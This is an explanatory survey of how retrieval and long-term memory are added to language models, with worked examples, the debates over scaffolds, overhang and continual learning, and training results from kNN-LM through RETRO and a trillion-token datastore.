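# Retrieval and long-term memory for language models: designs, evidence and effect on the pace of AI progress

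## How retrieval and memory are added to a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token, or fragment of text, is to come next. An English token is about four characters long. The program produces an answer, an essay or computer code by repeatedly adding a token and running again on the longer text.

Developers improve language models mainly by training larger models on more text with more computing power. They can also add software around a trained model without changing the model itself. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant pages. Long-term memory software keeps notes from one conversation for use in later ones.

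### What training fixes and what each request changes

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how likely it rates each token. The weights store what the model learned from its training text in a compressed, lossy form. The developer freezes them when training ends. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the model therefore does not keep learning while people use it.

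The context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, changes with each request. It usually holds the product maker's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the user's latest message. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. The model retains nothing of either, so the next call starts with no memory of them.

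Chat products hide the model's lack of memory between requests by resending the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless and tells them to send the full conversation with every request. A trial feature spares programmers some of this resending by holding the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it doesn't help a user who returns the next day.

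Suppose that on Monday someone tells a model without retrieval or added memory that she is allergic to nuts, and on Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for a cake recipe. The model may well suggest almonds, because Monday's conversation did not change its weights and nobody put the allergy in Tuesday's context window.

Lin uses "stateless" to mean only that the weights stay fixed during use. The product around the model may still keep logs, user profiles and documents for years and feed parts of them back into the context window. Whether an AI remembers a user therefore depends on the particular product and where it stores data.

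One reason not to put everything into the context window is its limited size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and estimates that 500,000 words take up about 670,000 tokens. A program that works for days and accumulates tool results and notes will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

### The scaffold and the agent loop

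A scaffold is the software around a model that controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. Many authors call this a "harness", including van Duijn and colleagues, whose textbook defines an agentic model as "LLM + Harness". An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again.

In the loop that *Memorix* (2026) describes, the model generates text, and if that text contains a tool call (a request in an agreed format to run a function or command), the scaffold runs the tool and appends the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a failing test might first output a call to open a file, and the scaffold would add the file's contents to the window. The agent might then output an edit, which the scaffold would apply before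 rerunning the test and appending the error message. The loop continues until the test passes or the budget runs out.

All the methods described below work through this loop. Short of changing the weights, the scaffold steers the model mainly by changing the text in the context window, and retrieval and memory are two ways of choosing that text.

### One retrieval request, step by step

Retrieval means finding passages in an outside collection, called the datastore, and placing them in the context window before the model answers. Researchers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes its two phases: preparing the datastore in advance, then searching it and answering when a question arrives.

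To prepare the documents, software strips them down to clean text and cuts them into passages, or "chunks". *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives a typical range of 100 to 1,000 tokens per passage. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend 300 to 500, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 10 to 15 per cent so that context is not lost at the cut. If the correct answer does not survive the cutting and filtering, no later step can recover it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an experiment that checks whether it survives at each of four passage sizes.

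Next, a second, much smaller model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the passage's position in a space of meanings. This model has been trained to place texts about similar things close together. The embedding model in that experiment, the freely available all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for a passage of any length. The software then stores the embeddings in an index, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly. Comparing a question with every passage in a large collection would take too long, so big systems search approximately and sometimes miss a good match.

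When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too. The software scores passages by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their vector lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The software ranks the passages by score, keeps the k best ("top-k" retrieval) and pastes them into the context window with the question.

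In a small example, a customer asks a shop's help desk, "How long do I have to return a broken kettle?" The datastore holds three passages, and each embedding has two invented numbers instead of 384. The question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Every embedding here has length 1, so the similarity between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
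|---|---|---|
| A. "Customers who receive damaged goods can send them back within 30 days." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| B. "Every kettle comes with a two-year guarantee on the heating element." | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.60 |
| C. "The shop opens from nine to five on weekdays." | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.00 |

With k = 2, the scaffold puts A and B into the context window, adds an instruction to answer from these passages and cite them, and runs the model. The model should answer 30 days and cite A, even though its weights contain nothing about this shop.

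Embeddings are useful because they can rank Passage A first even though it shares no words with the question. A plain keyword search would have put B first because of the word "kettle". Keyword search works better for text such as order numbers and part codes, which need an exact match. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore advise running both kinds of search, re-ranking the best hundred or so results with a slower and more accurate model, and passing six to twelve passages to the language model. Developers must choose these settings, and also whether the scaffold should rewrite the question before searching, split it into several, or run a search only when the model requests one.

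The kettle example has a weakness that changing k cannot fix. Suppose the datastore also held last year's policy, word for word the same except for "14 days". Its score would be almost identical to A's, because similarity measures what a passage is about, not whether it is still true. If the collection is fixed, a careful owner can manage this by adding dates or removing the old page. The problem is much bigger when the collection changes every day and nobody looks after it.

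### Memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading

Long-term memory is information written during one interaction, kept outside the context window and available in later interactions. *Agent Memory* (2026) treats it as retrieval extended from a fixed collection to one that the agent's own activity keeps changing, often with a separate store for each user. Du's survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), divides memory into writing, managing and reading. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the same three operations formation, evolution and retrieval.

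Suppose a shopping assistant's memory store contains one fact about a customer, her delivery address from 2022, 8 Station Road. In March she mentions that she has moved to 12 Mill Lane and complains at length about the removal firm.

The scaffold now has to select what to write to memory. Du warns that small talk and repeated greetings make later searches worse, so the scaffold doesn't save the whole conversation. Instead, it has the model extract what seems worth keeping, leaves out the removal firm, puts the address into a standard form and labels the record with the date and its source, the customer.

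The next step is managing the stored records. Because the new record contradicts an old one, the scaffold could overwrite the 2022 address, or keep it and mark it as out of date, which helps if she later asks where a parcel from last year went. According to Du, it is sensible to favor the newest record and to give a user's own statement more weight than something the agent inferred. Managing also includes merging duplicates and deleting records that are no longer needed. When the session ends, its context window is gone and the model's weights are unchanged, so the move has changed only a line or two in a database.

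In June the customer returns and asks for the same printer ink as last time. Her message contains no address, and a search with her exact words would probably find old ink orders but miss her move. Du points out that a user's latest message is often a poor search query, and that many systems neglect this problem. A scaffold can avoid it by loading a short customer profile at the start of every session, or by letting the model write its own query, such as "current delivery address". Either way, the record enters the context window and the model generates an order for 12 Mill Lane.

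Without the managing step, the store would hold two addresses that match "delivery address" about equally well, and the ink might go to Station Road. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran twelve memory systems through the same tests and found that those without such upkeep return stale facts.

Du writes the loop in two lines:

action(t) = π( x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t) )

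M(t+1) = U( M(t), x(t), action(t), o(t), r(t) )

M(t) is the store at step t, x(t) the latest input and g(t) the agent's goals. In the first line, R reads from the store and π, the model, picks an action. In the second, U writes to and manages the store, using the old store, the input, the action, its result o(t) and any signal of success r(t). Because the action depends on the store and the next store depends on the action, an error can affect later steps. In Du's words, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". If the customer once sends a present to her sister, and the scaffold wrongly records the sister's house as the customer's home address, the next order goes there too, and the record of that order then looks like confirmation of the address.

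A coding agent's memory may consist of ordinary files rather than a database of facts. These files can include rules for a project, patches the agent generated, and notes on earlier attempts. *Memorix* points out that such material reaches the context window in several ways. The scaffold loads some of it at the start, some takes effect only when the agent touches files in a certain folder, and some enters only when the agent opens it.

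### Where the information sits and who writes it

A longer context window and further training are alternatives to retrieval and long-term memory. All four can get a new fact into a model's answers. They differ in where the fact ends up and who puts it there, though people often discuss them as if they were interchangeable.

| Method | Where the information sits | Who writes it | How long it lasts |
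|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A datastore outside the model | Whoever maintains the collection | Until they change the collection |
| Long-term memory | A store outside the model, often one per user | The scaffold or the agent, during use | Across sessions, until something corrects or deletes it |
| Longer context window | The text of the current request | The user, the developer or the scaffold, afresh for each request | As long as that text stays in the window |
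| Further training | The weights | The developer, through a new training run | Until later training changes it |

A retrieval system over the shop's help pages would never contain the change of address. A very long context window would, but only if the scaffold saved every past conversation and sent them all again in June, which is already a crude form of memory. Further training could in principle store the address in the weights, but that would take a training run for a single house move, and the address would be hard to find afterwards. Du says most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model because facts in weights are hard to inspect, delete and update.

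A longer context window is the more serious alternative because it is so simple. However, *Agent Memory* notes that the computation needed to process a saved history grows with the square of its length, and that models routinely miss facts in the middle of a long text. *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that having a fact in the window does not guarantee that the model can use it. These findings come from particular generations of models, and better long-context models would weaken them. The system would still need a way to decide what to save and, for example, which of two saved addresses is current.

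The categories in the table overlap. Zhou and colleagues distinguish sharply between retrieval, a read-only step over a static collection, and memory, a store the agent can update. Hu and colleagues accept that this distinction held in the past but show how far it has blurred. Some retrieval systems now update their collections as they run, some memory systems write into the weights, and both research communities claim a few of the same designs. The third column probably still gives the most useful test, which is that a system has long-term memory, regardless of its label, if the system itself writes during use and reads the result in a later session.

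### Speed and predictability

Do these additions change how fast AI systems improve? And do they change how predictable AI is?

Du gives some reason to take the first question seriously, writing that whether an agent has memory often matters more than which of several models it uses. The claim rests on three results from quite different set-ups, so it justifies looking further but not much more. Even if the claim holds, memory might give a single improvement, after which progress continues at its old rate, or it might make each later improvement come sooner. To compare a single improvement with ordinary scaling, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an addition on a given test.

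The second question is really two, because "predictable" has two senses that people run together.

The predictability of progress is how well someone can say today what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. Forecasters relate the scores of past models to dates or training compute and extend the trend. Scaffolds could make these forecasts less accurate if they improved existing models in jumps between releases. This worry is known as overhang, meaning capability latent in existing models that could appear suddenly once someone builds the right scaffold. If scaffolds improve steadily, the trend may already include their effect.

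The predictability of a system's behaviour is how well someone who has tested the system can say what it will do next. Memory can make a system less predictable. Two copies of the shopping assistant with the same weights and scaffold will send ink to different addresses because their memory stores differ. Customers want this, but it also means that a test with an empty store is weak evidence about how the same assistant will behave after six months of use. Lin asks evaluators to test the whole deployed configuration, to report its prompts, settings, retrieval, tools and memory layers, and to check whether results hold up under small changes.

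Either kind of predictability can get worse without the other changing. An assistant's answers might become harder to predict with each month of stored history while average scores across the industry stay on trend. A model without memory that always picks the most likely token could give nearly the same answer to the same question every time, but this wouldn't help its owner predict what next year's models can do.

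## Theoretical arguments about the pace of progress

Several people have tried to predict whether better scaffolds, including retrieval and memory, will speed up AI progress. They often disagree because some are discussing the size of an improvement and others how long it lasts.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A retrieval system might add ten points to a model's score on a quiz, and a different scaffold might halve its errors in a coding test. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. They do this in four steps:

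1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score p without the addition.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the addition would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model trained with one unit of compute scores 60 on a general-knowledge quiz without retrieval and 70 with it. If models of the same family need five units to score 70 without retrieval, the gain from retrieval is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute.

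That figure of 5 applies only to the quiz. Five times the training compute would probably also improve the model's arithmetic and translation, but looking things up in an encyclopedia would not. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which helps only with arithmetic tasks. Their own figure for retrieval is above 43 on one set of texts but lower on others. The gain can also vary with the size of the model. A very high figure may mean only that extra training hardly helps on that test, because C′ is then very large even for a small rise in the score. Inventors of new methods also have a motive to publish the tests on which their methods do best.

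The measure cannot be calculated when no plain model can do the task. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many agent scaffolds, and suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. Much of long-term memory has the same problem. No amount of training on public text would teach a model that the ink customer has moved to 12 Mill Lane, so there is no C′ to estimate. The measure is easier to apply to retrieval from an encyclopedia, because a bigger model would have memorised more of the encyclopedia.

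### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in capability that leaves the later rate of improvement unchanged. A growth effect is a lasting change in that rate.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year, and that someone finds an addition worth a fivefold gain on every task (real additions are narrower). Progress then moves forward by

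log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.7 years

or a little over eight months. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One fivefold gain in year 1 | 1 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| A new fivefold gain every year | 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| One fivefold gain in year 1, which the next model makes redundant | 1 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |

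A single fivefold gain that lasts keeps the system eight months ahead for good, but yearly growth is still tenfold. A new fivefold gain every year raises yearly growth from tenfold to fiftyfold, so two years of ordinary progress take about 14 months. A gain that the next model makes redundant does not change the trend. All three additions give the same number in year 1, 50, so telling which case applies takes results from at least one more generation of models.

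How much time a gain saves also depends on how fast effective compute grows from other sources. If it only tripled each year, the same fivefold gain would bring progress forward by almost a year and a half.

Davidson and colleagues expect some additions to be "one time gains". Their example is majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer. There may not be a much better way to pick an answer. They think agent designs and tool use have more room to improve. They also suspect that several additions aimed at the same task together bring less than the product of their separate gains, but they lacked the data to check. If they are right, each new fivefold gain would be harder to find than the last.

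Forecasters also risk counting scaffolds twice. Suppose they measure tenfold growth, to which models already contribute a factor of five and scaffolds a factor of two. Further scaffold improvements would then only keep the trend going, and a forecaster who added them to it would overestimate growth.

### Overhang

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the overhang argument in 2023, while defending the publication of information about what language model agents can do. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot to overall performance, a small extra investment could later produce a large, sudden improvement. People who work on agents early make the easy improvements, which leaves fewer for a later rush.

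Christiano guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, half a day of that gain would be lost later, though he thought the loss could be anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. On his guess, early work on agents still speeds up progress slightly overall, but more of the progress comes while models are weak and less of it comes in a burst. He thought an extra day with very powerful systems was worth about two days in 2023, because safety research and policy would be more active by then, so he was unsure whether faster work on agents was good or bad on balance.

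One commenter objected that Auto-GPT, an early scaffold that had a model divide a goal into subtasks, did not work. The commenter expected progress to come from training models on whole tasks, without people designing the steps, which would leave little scaffold overhang to use up. Christiano answered that models already did much better when they reasoned through a problem before answering, and he offered to bet that the performance gaps between immediate answers, step-by-step reasoning and tool use would widen. Elsewhere, another critic of overhang arguments doubted that techniques for getting more out of weak models carry over to stronger ones. If they don't, each new model may bring a new overhang that developers can't use up in advance.

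An older version of the argument concerns computer hardware. Its supporters wanted AI to advance quickly so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computers, leaving no large stock of idle machines that could suddenly be put to use. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It) calls this "a pretty bad argument" and describes racing ahead as suicidal, since nobody is close to knowing how to align such systems. This is a strong objection to racing, but it doesn't settle whether early work makes progress smoother.

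In 2025, users of the forum LessWrong debated whether an overhang already existed. Alfour (2025), in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, pointed out that most of the abilities people now associate with GPT-3 were unknown when OpenAI released it. Companies put far more work into the next model than into studying the last one, so he expected untapped capability to build up. Safety tests would then underestimate what models could do, and a model might pass a danger threshold before anyone noticed.

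Several commenters disagreed. One thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to bring out the most accessible abilities. They conceded that spending far more computation on each answer might show capabilities six to twelve months early, but at an impractical price. Another cited SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, on which Claude 4 Opus scored 67 per cent with little more than a command line and 74 per cent with more tooling. Someone in the same thread said it was not obvious that the best scaffold of the next three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model.

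At the illustrative rate of tenfold growth a year, six months of growth is a factor of about 3.2. If three years of scaffold work brought no more than that, scaffolds would contribute less than 1.5x a year, a real but small contribution compared with tenfold growth.

Alfour replied that scaffolds were the main cause of the success of coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code. When another commenter asked what useful thing current models could do with better elicitation, he listed methods such as better prompts, fine-tuning and sampling, but didn't name a task. He argued that in three years people will know much more about using today's models, just as they know more now than they did three years ago. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how much more today's models could do.

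The thread has better evidence that the overhang is uneven. One commenter estimated that the scaffolds for AI Village, where agents do everyday computer work, and Vending-Bench, where they run a vending business, had received at most a tenth of the hours that went into Claude Code. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's account of an agent that ran a small shop, in which Anthropic attributed many of the agent's mistakes to missing scaffolding. The gap between a model's score in a given set-up and what it could score with better scaffolding or prompting (the elicitation gap) may therefore be small in coding and much larger in work that has had less commercial attention.

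Someone in the same thread asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level if engineers applied everything they have learned since. The answer could settle much of this. If the old models caught up with their weights unchanged, the overhang was real and scaffolds could release it. If they stayed well behind, most of the progress came from the models. The test has to keep the weights fixed because one of the sceptics took the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, as evidence of an overhang in training, and releasing that kind of overhang requires a new training run.

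### Unhobbling

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) names three sources of progress: training compute, better algorithms and "unhobbling", which includes scaffolds. He estimates that compute and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make the tenfold growth used above. "Unhobbling" is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has and that turn a chatbot into an agent. The changes he hopes for include a context window long enough to brief a model like a new employee, more computation for each answer, and full use of a computer. The long context window would serve some of the functions of long-term memory.

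*Situational awareness summarized part 1* explains that Aschenbrenner estimates the effect of unhobbling and reports it as effective compute, although the effect is hard to measure. One critic accepted that prompting and scaffolding make models better but saw no reason to expect exponential gains from them, and so no basis for counting them in orders of magnitude. This objection is stronger than it may look, because a compute-equivalent gain often has no meaning when a chatbot becomes an agent, since the bare chatbot can't do the agent's tasks at all. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on gains that effective compute can't properly express.

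The unhobbling metaphor also suggests a level effect, meaning a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate, because a hobble tied around a horse's legs comes off only once. Unhobbling would sustain faster growth only if engineers removed a new and equally serious restriction every year. Aschenbrenner's own conclusion doesn't require that, since one large step at the right time would be enough, but extending his trend line further into the future does.

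Another sceptic found the gap between chatbots and agents "stubbornly large" and doubted that computer access would help much until someone solved the problem of working memory. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the sceptic conceded that extra computation per answer could improve reasoning. This supports one of Aschenbrenner's predictions, although o3 needed further training as well as more computation.

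The case for unhobbling would be stronger if an existing model started to complete whole jobs once it had the background documents, enough time and a computer. If an agent has all of these and still fails in the same places, the limit is probably in the model.

### Absorption

In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that, over decades of AI research, people who built their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into a program often succeeded at first but later lost to those who used more general methods and more computing power. If the same holds for scaffolds, hand-written rules for dividing up a task will help only until a stronger model makes them unnecessary. Software companies have been planning around this possibility for years. In *Pushing the frontier*, Pike described teams in 2024 asking about their current difficulties, "Will this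 problem still matter when GPT-5 comes out?"

LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, reports that newer models can find security vulnerabilities with a very simple set-up where older models cannot. A short script goes through a program's files one by one and asks the model to find a vulnerability, giving the current file as a hint. The script calls Claude Code, which is itself a scaffold with a loop and tools, so the stronger model still needed the loop even though it no longer needed elaborate instructions.

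Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, show that ideas move in both directions between AI systems and models. Users first got models to reason step by step by prompting them to, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do so. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined two separate neural networks, which its successor AlphaGo Zero merged into one. OneGen combines retrieval and answering in one model. In the other direction, capable language models led people to invent retrieval-augmented generation, and its weaknesses led to further designs such as GraphRAG.

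Absorption can therefore make a scaffold look less valuable than it was. Once developers have trained the scaffold's trick into the model, its measured gain falls to zero. But the model still uses the trick, and without the scaffold the developers might have found it later or not at all.

Other evidence suggests that improving either the model or the scaffold makes the other more useful. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from additions, and that small versions of Toolformer, a model trained to call tools, struggled to learn to use them. In *AI #132 Part 2*, thezvi reports a prediction by the policy researcher Miles Brundage that differences in capability will depend increasingly on safety restrictions, computation per answer and scaffolding, and less on big gaps between the core models. Brundage could well be right, but his prediction has little bearing on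 pace because it concerns differences between systems available at the same time.

A scaffold provides both procedures and information, and separating the two resolves part of the disagreement. Training can teach a model a procedure, such as when to search or how to split a question, but not information that doesn't exist yet, such as the returns policy a shop will write next month. Even OneGen still needs a collection to search. Much of today's memory software consists of procedures for extracting, merging and ranking notes, and stronger models will probably take over a good deal of that work. They should still need the store itself, and may get more out of it by writing better notes and queries.

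To test this, researchers could run the same scaffold on several generations of models and compare each result with the same model in a bare agent loop. A gain that shrinks in newer models would support absorption, while a steady or growing one would support the view that the two are complements. The tasks must be hard enough to leave room for improvement, because a scaffold can add at most five percentage points once the bare loop scores 95 per cent.

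### Continual learning

The three arguments so far concern additions that people know how to make. Another argument holds that the important addition, continual learning, is still missing. Continual learning would let a model keep improving as it works, and *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists it among the open problems.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning limits the usefulness of language models more than people who look at test scores realise. An employee becomes more useful over six months by learning how the company works and correcting many small mistakes, whereas a model starts each session at the same level. Users can write longer instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

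The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) raises a related difficulty about what a model would need to work like a senior engineer. Giving it enough written background on a project might be sufficient, but somebody would have to write that background anew for each project.

"A Definition of AGI" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI models on ten areas of ability found in a well-educated adult. GPT-5 got a little over half of the total points but, like GPT-4, none for storing long-term memories. The paper treats long context windows and retrieval as workarounds and gives no credit for them in the memory storage score. Someone who evaluated the whole product, including these workarounds, would score it differently. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists memory and continuous learning among the functions that current AI may lack, but calls all of this "debatable" because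 ChatGPT already has a form of memory.

The critics of the zero score have a good case for facts. An ink order can reach the customer whether the model has her address in its weights or looks it up in a database. The case is harder to make for skills, because a bookkeeper who has closed the accounts fifty times has learned more than a list of notes is likely to contain. Experiments on stored experience are needed to find out how much of that learning an agent can keep as text.

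Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that models might get the benefits of continual learning without any change to their weights. They can already learn from examples in the context window, so further scaling and a long enough window might be sufficient. This depends on models becoming much better at using very long texts, which has been a weakness.

Patel expects usefulness to lag for now and then jump when someone solves the problem. If the solution only let each system learn one job, that would be a level effect, perhaps a very large one. But Patel also expects copies of a model to pool what they learn in different jobs. Every month of use would then improve all the copies, which could be a growth effect. Ordinary benchmarks would be a poor guide to either effect, since most start with an empty memory store and finish within hours or days. Scores could rise as expected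 even if agents got no better at a job over their first hundred days.

Testing Patel's claim would require following agents and newly hired people through months of the same work. The claim would gain support if the agents' performance stayed flat no matter how well the scaffold recorded notes, while the new employees overtook them. It would lose support if agents with fixed weights and a good memory store improved about as fast as the employees, or if companies successfully assigned long-running jobs to systems that don't learn at all.

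## Training experiments: how far a datastore can replace training

Researchers can measure a datastore's compute-equivalent gain most easily when they train the models themselves, because they then control how much text each model sees. These experiments can also test for absorption, because retrieval should help bigger models less if they have already memorised the datastore's contents.

Many of the experiments score a model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely next words. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

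### From kNN-LM to RETRO

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a datastore to a finished language model without training it further. Their method, kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours"), first runs the model over a collection of text. At every position it stores the embedding that the model computes for the preceding words, together with the word that came next. When the model has to continue a new text, the software finds the 1,024 stored embeddings closest to the current one and turns their next words into probabilities, with closer neighbours counting for more. It then mixes these with the model's own probabilities:

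p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and λ is the weight given to the neighbours. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the right surname in a biography, and the neighbours assign it 0.6. If λ is 0.25, the mixture assigns it 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether a datastore can replace training, using Wikipedia text and a model of 247 million parameters. The model had a perplexity of 19.59 when trained on 100 million tokens and 15.17 when trained on about 3 billion. The lowest perplexity, 13.73, came from training on the 100 million tokens and retrieving from a datastore of the 3 billion. Retrieving text therefore worked better than training on it, at least for a model this small, which can't memorise much of 3 billion tokens. Retrieval helped most with names, facts and near-copies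 of stored sentences.

kNN-LM takes single next words from the datastore, and the model never reads the passages they came from. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had the model read whole passages and trained the search along with it. Their training hides some words in a sentence, retrieves passages that might help, and asks the model to fill the gaps:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) p(z | x)

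The sum runs over the passages z. The first factor is the probability of the right words y given the sentence x and a passage, and the second is the probability that the retriever picks that passage. Training raises a passage's relevance score when the passage makes the right words more likely than the average passage does. For a sentence containing "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", the retriever learns to favour a passage about pyramidions. But the passage embeddings go out of date as the retriever learns, so REALM must re-embed the whole collection every few hundred training steps.

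RAG, which Lewis and colleagues published the same year, popularised the term retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), Lewis and colleagues started from a retriever already trained to match questions with passages, fine-tuned it, and trained a second network to write the answer. By contrast, REALM could only copy its answers from a passage. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries with answers from Wikipedia, REALM answered 40.4 per cent correctly and RAG 44.5 per cent.

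Borgeaud and colleagues' system, RETRO, brought retrieval to much larger models and datastores. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches the datastore for similar passages and fetches them along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in the original document. A small extra network encodes these passages. Some layers of the main network then use cross-attention, which lets each position in the next chunk draw on the most useful parts of the encoded passages. The retrieved text enters the middle of the network instead of the context window. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains that RETRO encodes each passage separately because the computation needed to process them together would grow with the square of their combined length.

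RETRO keeps its embedding model frozen, so it does not have to re-embed the datastore during training as REALM does. It also stores one embedding per chunk, where kNN-LM stores one per token, so its index of Wikipedia takes up 215 gigabytes instead of 15 terabytes. These two choices made a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens practical.

With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO beat Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. Borgeaud and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. The models also differed in their training data, so this comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of retrieval. A better comparison is with a plain model of nearly the same size from the same team. Against that model, retrieval helped as much as a roughly tenfold increase in parameters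 on some texts, and the benefit did not shrink between 150 million and 7 billion parameters. RETRO brought no improvement on mathematics problems or technical chat logs. On Natural Questions it scored 45.5 per cent, hardly better than RAG, which used a much smaller model.

A datastore this large may also contain the test text. On one set of Wikipedia articles, retrieval from the full datastore cut perplexity from about 23 to 3.9, partly because the datastore held copies of the articles. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match in the training data. RETRO still did better than the model without retrieval, so copying explains only part of the gain.

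### A trillion-token datastore

RETRO needed a special network and a private datastore. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether very large datastores also help ordinary models that read retrieved passages in the context window. Its public datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens. Most of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. For each question, the software added the three best passages, each 256 words long, to the context window. The models came from the freely available Llama-2, Llama-3, Pythia and OLMo families.

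Building a datastore takes far less compute than training on the same text. An embedding model processes each token once, whereas training also requires calculating how to adjust every weight. A common estimate is two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. Shao and colleagues used an embedding model with 177 million parameters, which needs about 0.35 billion operations per token. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 42 billion, roughly 120 times as many. This comparison leaves out the compute used to answer requests, which rises because each request now requires a search and a longer text to process.

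The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 show where the datastore helped. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, MedQA of medical exam questions, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. All scores are percentages.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia from 2018 only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
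| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the two sets of factual questions, this model needed a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens to beat both the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and the newer Llama-3 8B without retrieval. The gains on MMLU were smaller but grew steadily with the size of the datastore. On MedQA, larger datastores mainly helped the weaker Llama-2 7B. Retrieval never made a smaller model outperform a larger one on MMLU or MedQA.

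Comparing the Pythia and OLMo models helps explain the difference. OLMo had more and better training data, but with retrieval the two families did about equally well on factual questions for the same training compute. Models apparently learn early to copy an answer out of a passage. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed close to random guessing even with 12 billion parameters and a datastore, while OLMo improved with retrieval. A model seems to need some ability in a subject before passages about it help.

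Shao and colleagues got better results from a fixed amount of training compute by using part of it for a datastore. They also found no clear point at which a bigger datastore stopped helping. However, they approximated shorter training runs with snapshots taken partway through longer ones, and such snapshots may score lower than models whose training was planned to end there.

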